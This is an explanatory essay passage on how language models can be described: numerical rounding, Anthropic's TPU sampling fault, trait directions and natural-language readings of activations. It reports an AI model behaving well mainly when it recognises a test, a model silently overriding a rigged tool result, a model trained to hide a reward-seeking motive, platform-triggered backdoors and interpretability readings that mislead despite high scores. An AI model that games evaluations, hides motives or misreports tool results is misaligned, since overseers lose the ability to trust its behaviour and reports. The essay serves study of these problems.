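Rounding can change the wording of most long answers but have little effect on how many are correct. For the DeepSeek model on MATH500, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups was about 1 percentage point. It was about 9 points on AIME 2024, but that test has only 30 problems, so one answer changes accuracy by more than 3 points. By comparison, rephrasing the sentences in the names task lowered Llama 3's score by 27 points, and a model with random weights produces only gibberish.

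Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, report a larger effect from running the same models with six different programs, keeping the weights, prompts and chip the same. One model's score on a test of school mathematics varied by 16.6 points, while another's varied by only 0.38. They attribute the differences partly to default settings that change how a program processes the tokens' scores, so we can't put the whole effect down to rounding.

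A language model can compress a file by predicting its contents, but the machine that restores the file has to calculate the same probabilities as the one that compressed it, so even a tiny difference can corrupt the file. According to *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (2026), running the two steps on different hardware or software often turns the file into nonsense.

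### A compiler fault in Claude

In August and early September 2025, some users of Claude complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this to three separate faults. One sent requests to the wrong servers, another was a configuration error on some servers, and the third involved a compiler and numerical precision.

Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs. The network calculates a probability for every possible next token. Other software then keeps the most probable tokens, typically enough for their probabilities to add up to 99% or 99.9%, and picks one of them at random. In December 2024, engineers noticed that on TPUs the most probable token was occasionally missing when the temperature was zero.

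The network calculated the probabilities in BF16, a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some later operations to 32 bits to make them faster. As a result, operations that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes disagreed. For example, 0.3004 and 0.3001 round to the same number in BF16 but differ in 32 bits. The engineers added a workaround.

In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a worse fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. It was supposed to make mistakes only about very improbable tokens, but on TPUs it sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The fault also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same code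 gave correct results on ordinary processors.

Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude 3.5 Haiku, and researchers had traced how this model adds 36 and 59. If the network correctly gives 95 the highest probability but the faulty step then drops 95 from the list, the model has to write something else. We could know everything about how the network adds and still not find the cause, because the weights are unchanged and the mistake happens after the network has finished its calculation.

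We could tell from a description of the algorithm that 95 was the expected answer, and so that something had gone wrong, but we would have to examine the compiled code to find out what. Anthropic's usual evaluations also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company eventually switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens and used 32-bit numbers for more of the operations.

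### Speed and cost

Engineers can avoid most rounding differences, but doing so slows the model down. Yuan and colleagues say that a model needs twice as much memory and time with 32-bit arithmetic as with BF16. In a test by Thinking Machines, producing 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 seconds with the improved version that keeps the order of addition constant.

When a language model writes text, the chip spends much of its time reading weights from memory. Yuan and colleagues stored the weights in 16 bits to save memory and converted them to 32 bits when needed, but their method wrote each converted matrix back to memory and then read it again. Cooper and colleagues instead converted the weights inside the chip, just before multiplying. This halved the weight data the chip had to read for 32-bit arithmetic, and the whole process ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast.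 The algorithm doesn't explain this difference in speed, since it is the same in both versions.

### Attacks from below

An attacker can exploit behaviour that the higher-level description leaves out or rules out. For example, the description of Euclid's algorithm leaves out running time. But the chip that can only subtract takes much longer for some inputs than for others, so someone who times it learns something about the inputs. Attackers have used timing to discover secret keys, so developers of cryptographic software added options that keep the running time constant.

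Rounding creates similar weaknesses in neural networks. In earlier work, Schlögl and colleagues constructed inputs that get different labels on different hardware. They also cite attacks on programs meant to prove that a network is safe. These attacks work because such a proof can assume exact arithmetic even though the chip rounds its results.

Pape and colleagues mention research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours in a model, and how numerical differences between platforms can activate them. Testing such a model on one platform might miss misbehaviour that occurs on another. Even without a backdoor, the success rate of prompts designed to get round one model's safety training varied by 8.9 percentage points between the programs that Pape and colleagues used to run it.

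Rounding also makes it harder to catch a company that secretly uses a smaller, cheaper model than the one a customer paid for. An auditor could repeat the calculation and compare the results, but an honest company's numbers might also differ slightly because it used a different chip. If the auditor ignores small differences, a dishonest company may be able to hide changes among them.

Badash and colleagues want to remove this excuse by imitating each chip's arithmetic exactly on an ordinary processor. Their imitation matched every bit of the results in 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices. They haven't yet built it into a complete model, which would also require reproducing other operations, such as attention.

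## Can descriptions above the algorithm explain more?

In Dennett's Game of Life example, we can predict the grid's next move faster by thinking about chess than by updating its cells. People take a similar shortcut when they describe a language model's task, character or beliefs instead of the steps of its computation. We can judge these descriptions by the same standards as descriptions of an algorithm, including how well they predict new cases and the effects of interventions.

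### Errors that follow from the training objective

Language models are first trained to predict the next token, though users may ask them to do other tasks, such as decoding a secret message. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues used this training task to predict the mistakes models would make on other tasks. They expected models to be more accurate when the right answer was probable text, even when probability was irrelevant to the task.

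Bayes' theorem shows why this might happen:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{message})\propto P(\text{message}\mid\text{answer})\times P(\text{answer}).$$

The last factor is how probable the answer is as ordinary text. In a cipher that moves each letter one place along the alphabet, "cot" becomes "dpu". Only "cot" can produce "dpu", so the first factor is 0 for every other word, and it doesn't matter how common "cot" is. But if a model decodes imperfectly, its evidence might favour "cot" over "cat" by only 4 to 1. The probability of "cot" is then 4/5, or 80%, if the two words are equally probable in the sentence, but 4/14, or 29%, if "cat" is ten times as probable there.

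McCoy and colleagues chose ciphers partly because coded text is rare, so they expected models to make enough mistakes to study. Ku and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4 decoded 51% of the coded messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words.

Making this prediction didn't require looking at the weights or proposing an algorithm. We could have found the same pattern by running the model on many messages, but only if we had thought of sorting them by the probability of the answer.

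Since GPT-4, developers have added training that rewards correct answers. If the objective explains the errors, this change should weaken the effect. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. It did much better on many of the tasks, but it was still more accurate and needed less reasoning when the answer was probable.

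The objective can't explain why a particular message comes out wrong. It also can't explain why two models with the same objective make different mistakes, just as "matrix multiplication" can't explain a difference between two networks that both multiply matrices.

### Belief and character

Dennett used the term **intentional stance** for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what the system ought to believe, given what it could have observed, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then we predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics, and the design stance, which assumes that a thing will work as its designer intended. The design stance is enough to predict what an alarm clock will do, but the intentional stance is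 usually a much quicker way to predict a chess program's moves.

Dennett holds that a system has beliefs, in the sense that matters, if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour. But several sets of beliefs and wants can fit the same behaviour in a language model. A model that does nothing harmful in a safety test may be disposed to behave well everywhere, or it may have recognised the test. Both descriptions predict the same test results but different behaviour elsewhere, so researchers have started looking for evidence in the model's activations.

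To find a trait or belief, they typically average the activations from cases where the model shows it and subtract the average from cases where it doesn't. The difference is a direction. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses such directions for both measurement and control. If $a$ is the list of activations at one layer and $x$ is the direction, the strength of the trait is

$$s=\langle a,x\rangle,$$

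which means multiplying each activation by the matching number in $x$ and adding the results. To change the trait, the researchers replace $a$ with

$$\tilde a=a+\beta x,$$

where a positive $\beta$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. With two units, activations of (1, 2) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), the strength is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Setting $\beta$ to −2 changes the activations to (−0.2, 0.4) and the strength to 0.2. The researchers compare these measurements with what the model does, such as how many dollars it shares with another player.

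*A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how researchers at Anthropic used such a direction to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing safety tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

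The description "it behaves well" fitted the original results perfectly, but "it behaves well when it recognises a test" also predicts the effect of the intervention. The increase in bad behaviour is more certain than the figure of 8%. Subtracting the direction removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, so the rate without any awareness could be higher. The subtraction might also have disturbed the model in other ways, which could have caused some of the bad behaviour.

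Directions for character traits vary in how much control they give. In *PERSONA* (2026), traits generally became stronger as the researchers added more of the matching direction, but self-interest and other traits that conflict with safety training resisted even large additions. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) also found resistant traits and concludes that a set of trait directions is more like a map of what training has encouraged or suppressed than a row of sliders. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a study of the "Big Five" personality traits in which directions detected traits well but were weaker at changing them. So a direction that measures a trait well may still be a poor guide to what causes the behaviour, as with the probes that detect information a model doesn't use.

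### Reading activations in plain language

Researchers can look for a direction only if they already have a trait or belief in mind. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that doesn't need a question in advance. It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The first copy receives the activations for one token at one layer and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second receives only this text and tries to reproduce the original activations. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close. The score is

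$$1-\frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean}},$$

so it is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the mean. The tools in the study reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The text can score well without being true or even readable. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the score improved. Training for both copies now begins with summaries in which another model, Claude Opus 4.5, guesses what a language model might be attending to at a given point in a text.

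Since a good score isn't enough, the researchers check the readings in other ways, such as editing one to see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the reading at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the reading to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings for the second line, although the edit worked only about half the time.

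Another check is to look for independent evidence. In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The readings indicated that the model had already worked out 491 before using the tool, and deception appeared in them only at the token where it gave its answer. A separate method, which traces how features affect one another, also showed that the model had calculated the answer in advance. "It already had an answer and relied on that" therefore explains the behavior better than a plan to deceive the user about the tool's output, and we can accept this explanation without knowing how the model did the arithmetic.

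Because nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is in a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect this belief. Signs of the belief appeared in the readings more often when they added a direction for test awareness, and tended to appear less often when they made the prompts more realistic. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in the readings on 26% of the problems in a well-known programming test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. These percentages can be used to compare situations, but they don't measure how strongly the model believes anything.

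The tool also helped in an exercise where the researchers knew the right answer. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it expected a flawed grading system to reward, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this motive. AI agents then tried to discover the motive without seeing the training data. They succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool's readings and in less than 3% without them.

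### When the readings are wrong

The readings often include details that aren't in the text. For example, one reading of the rabbit couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. For Opus 4.6, claims about a text's general theme were accurate 64% of the time, compared with 24% for claims about specific details. A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the readings of several nearby tokens, so the researchers look for repeated themes. They can also check claims about the text against the text itself, but false claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch.

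*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests whether the reconstruction score can expose false readings. The researchers trained two versions of the tool for a small Qwen model, starting one on ordinary summaries and the other on summaries in which they had asked Claude to make every statement false. The first version finished with a score of 0.70 and the second with 0.68, yet 99.3% of the second version's claims were implausible. Even in the first version, only 7.6% of claims were plausible at the end of training, down from 21% at the start.

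A few true details may be enough to rebuild most of the activations. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when the rest of its summary was false, and a version of the tool that used only the last paragraph of each summary scored 0.67. The false claims may also have followed a pattern that the second copy learned to decode. Either way, two flexible networks can pass information through a text that misleads human readers, much as a flexible alignment map can match an algorithm to a network that doesn't run it.

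The experiment used one small model and little training data, and the readings of Opus 4.6 were accurate far more often despite a lower reconstruction score, so it is weak evidence about how often the larger tool is wrong. But it is strong evidence that a reading can be false despite a high score. Google DeepMind's team learned something similar from sparse autoencoders, and regrets spending much of 2024 improving reconstruction when it would have learned more from tests on practical tasks.

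Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the first copy might also add conclusions that the activations don't contain. Simpler tools are less able to do this. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, read concepts from a model's middle layers with the J++ lens, which applies a single linear map at each layer. However, the lens produces individual words rather than sentences.

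A reading also describes the activations at one point, so it can't reveal the algorithm that produced them. Describing the activations for a single token takes about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to do this for every token of a long conversation.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, tried to describe a whole turn of a conversation by averaging its activations before looking for features. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. (The answer is 88.) The features of individual tokens were mostly about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the average was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Averaging made the gist easier to see, and an AI judge preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But averaging also lost details that distinguish one turn from another.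 When the judge had to pick out the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with those of individual tokens.

### Should researchers start from the top?

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns across many neurons, such as trait directions, before individual neurons and circuits. They argue that language models, like the weather and the brain, have huge numbers of parts that interact weakly. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contribution of each neuron.

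They also argue that a short account of the mechanism may not exist. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while people can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the weights do, a much smaller model could probably do the same job. They add that bottom-up research has a poor record. For example, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the neurons behind one ability in a model with 70 billion weights, and those neurons explained less when the format of the questions changed slightly.

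Attempts to interpret individual neurons look more successful now. In 2023, a project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started that project, estimates from preliminary audits of a Qwen model that about 90% of its neurons have one main function, if each neuron's positive and negative responses are counted separately. But knowing what individual neurons respond to still doesn't provide a short account of how they work together.

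Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards higher-level descriptions. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team used to aim mainly for a complete account of models' mechanisms, which has proved difficult. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within about 18 months, and to describing what models do at different levels of abstraction. Translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring of models in use on tools that do this. But Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

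The main objection to high-level descriptions is that they can fit ordinary behaviour but fail in unusual cases, where a mistake may do the most harm. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar objection to mechanistic explanations, arguing that compressing a model into a few core features loses the rare cases. But a high-level description such as "this model is honest" is far shorter than any circuit, so it should lose even more of them.

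*Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that the same personality could be safe when given to a model by one method and dangerous when given by another. A description of the personality therefore wasn't enough to predict whether a model would be safe. In one version of Llama 3.1, comparing the directions for personality traits with the direction for refusing requests partly explained the results, though the researchers don't expect that explanation to work for every model.

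Training can create the same problem. Lindsey reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If developers train a model to be honest and then test it in similar situations, the description "it is honest" may predict every test result but still be wrong for a kind of request that was in neither the training nor the tests.
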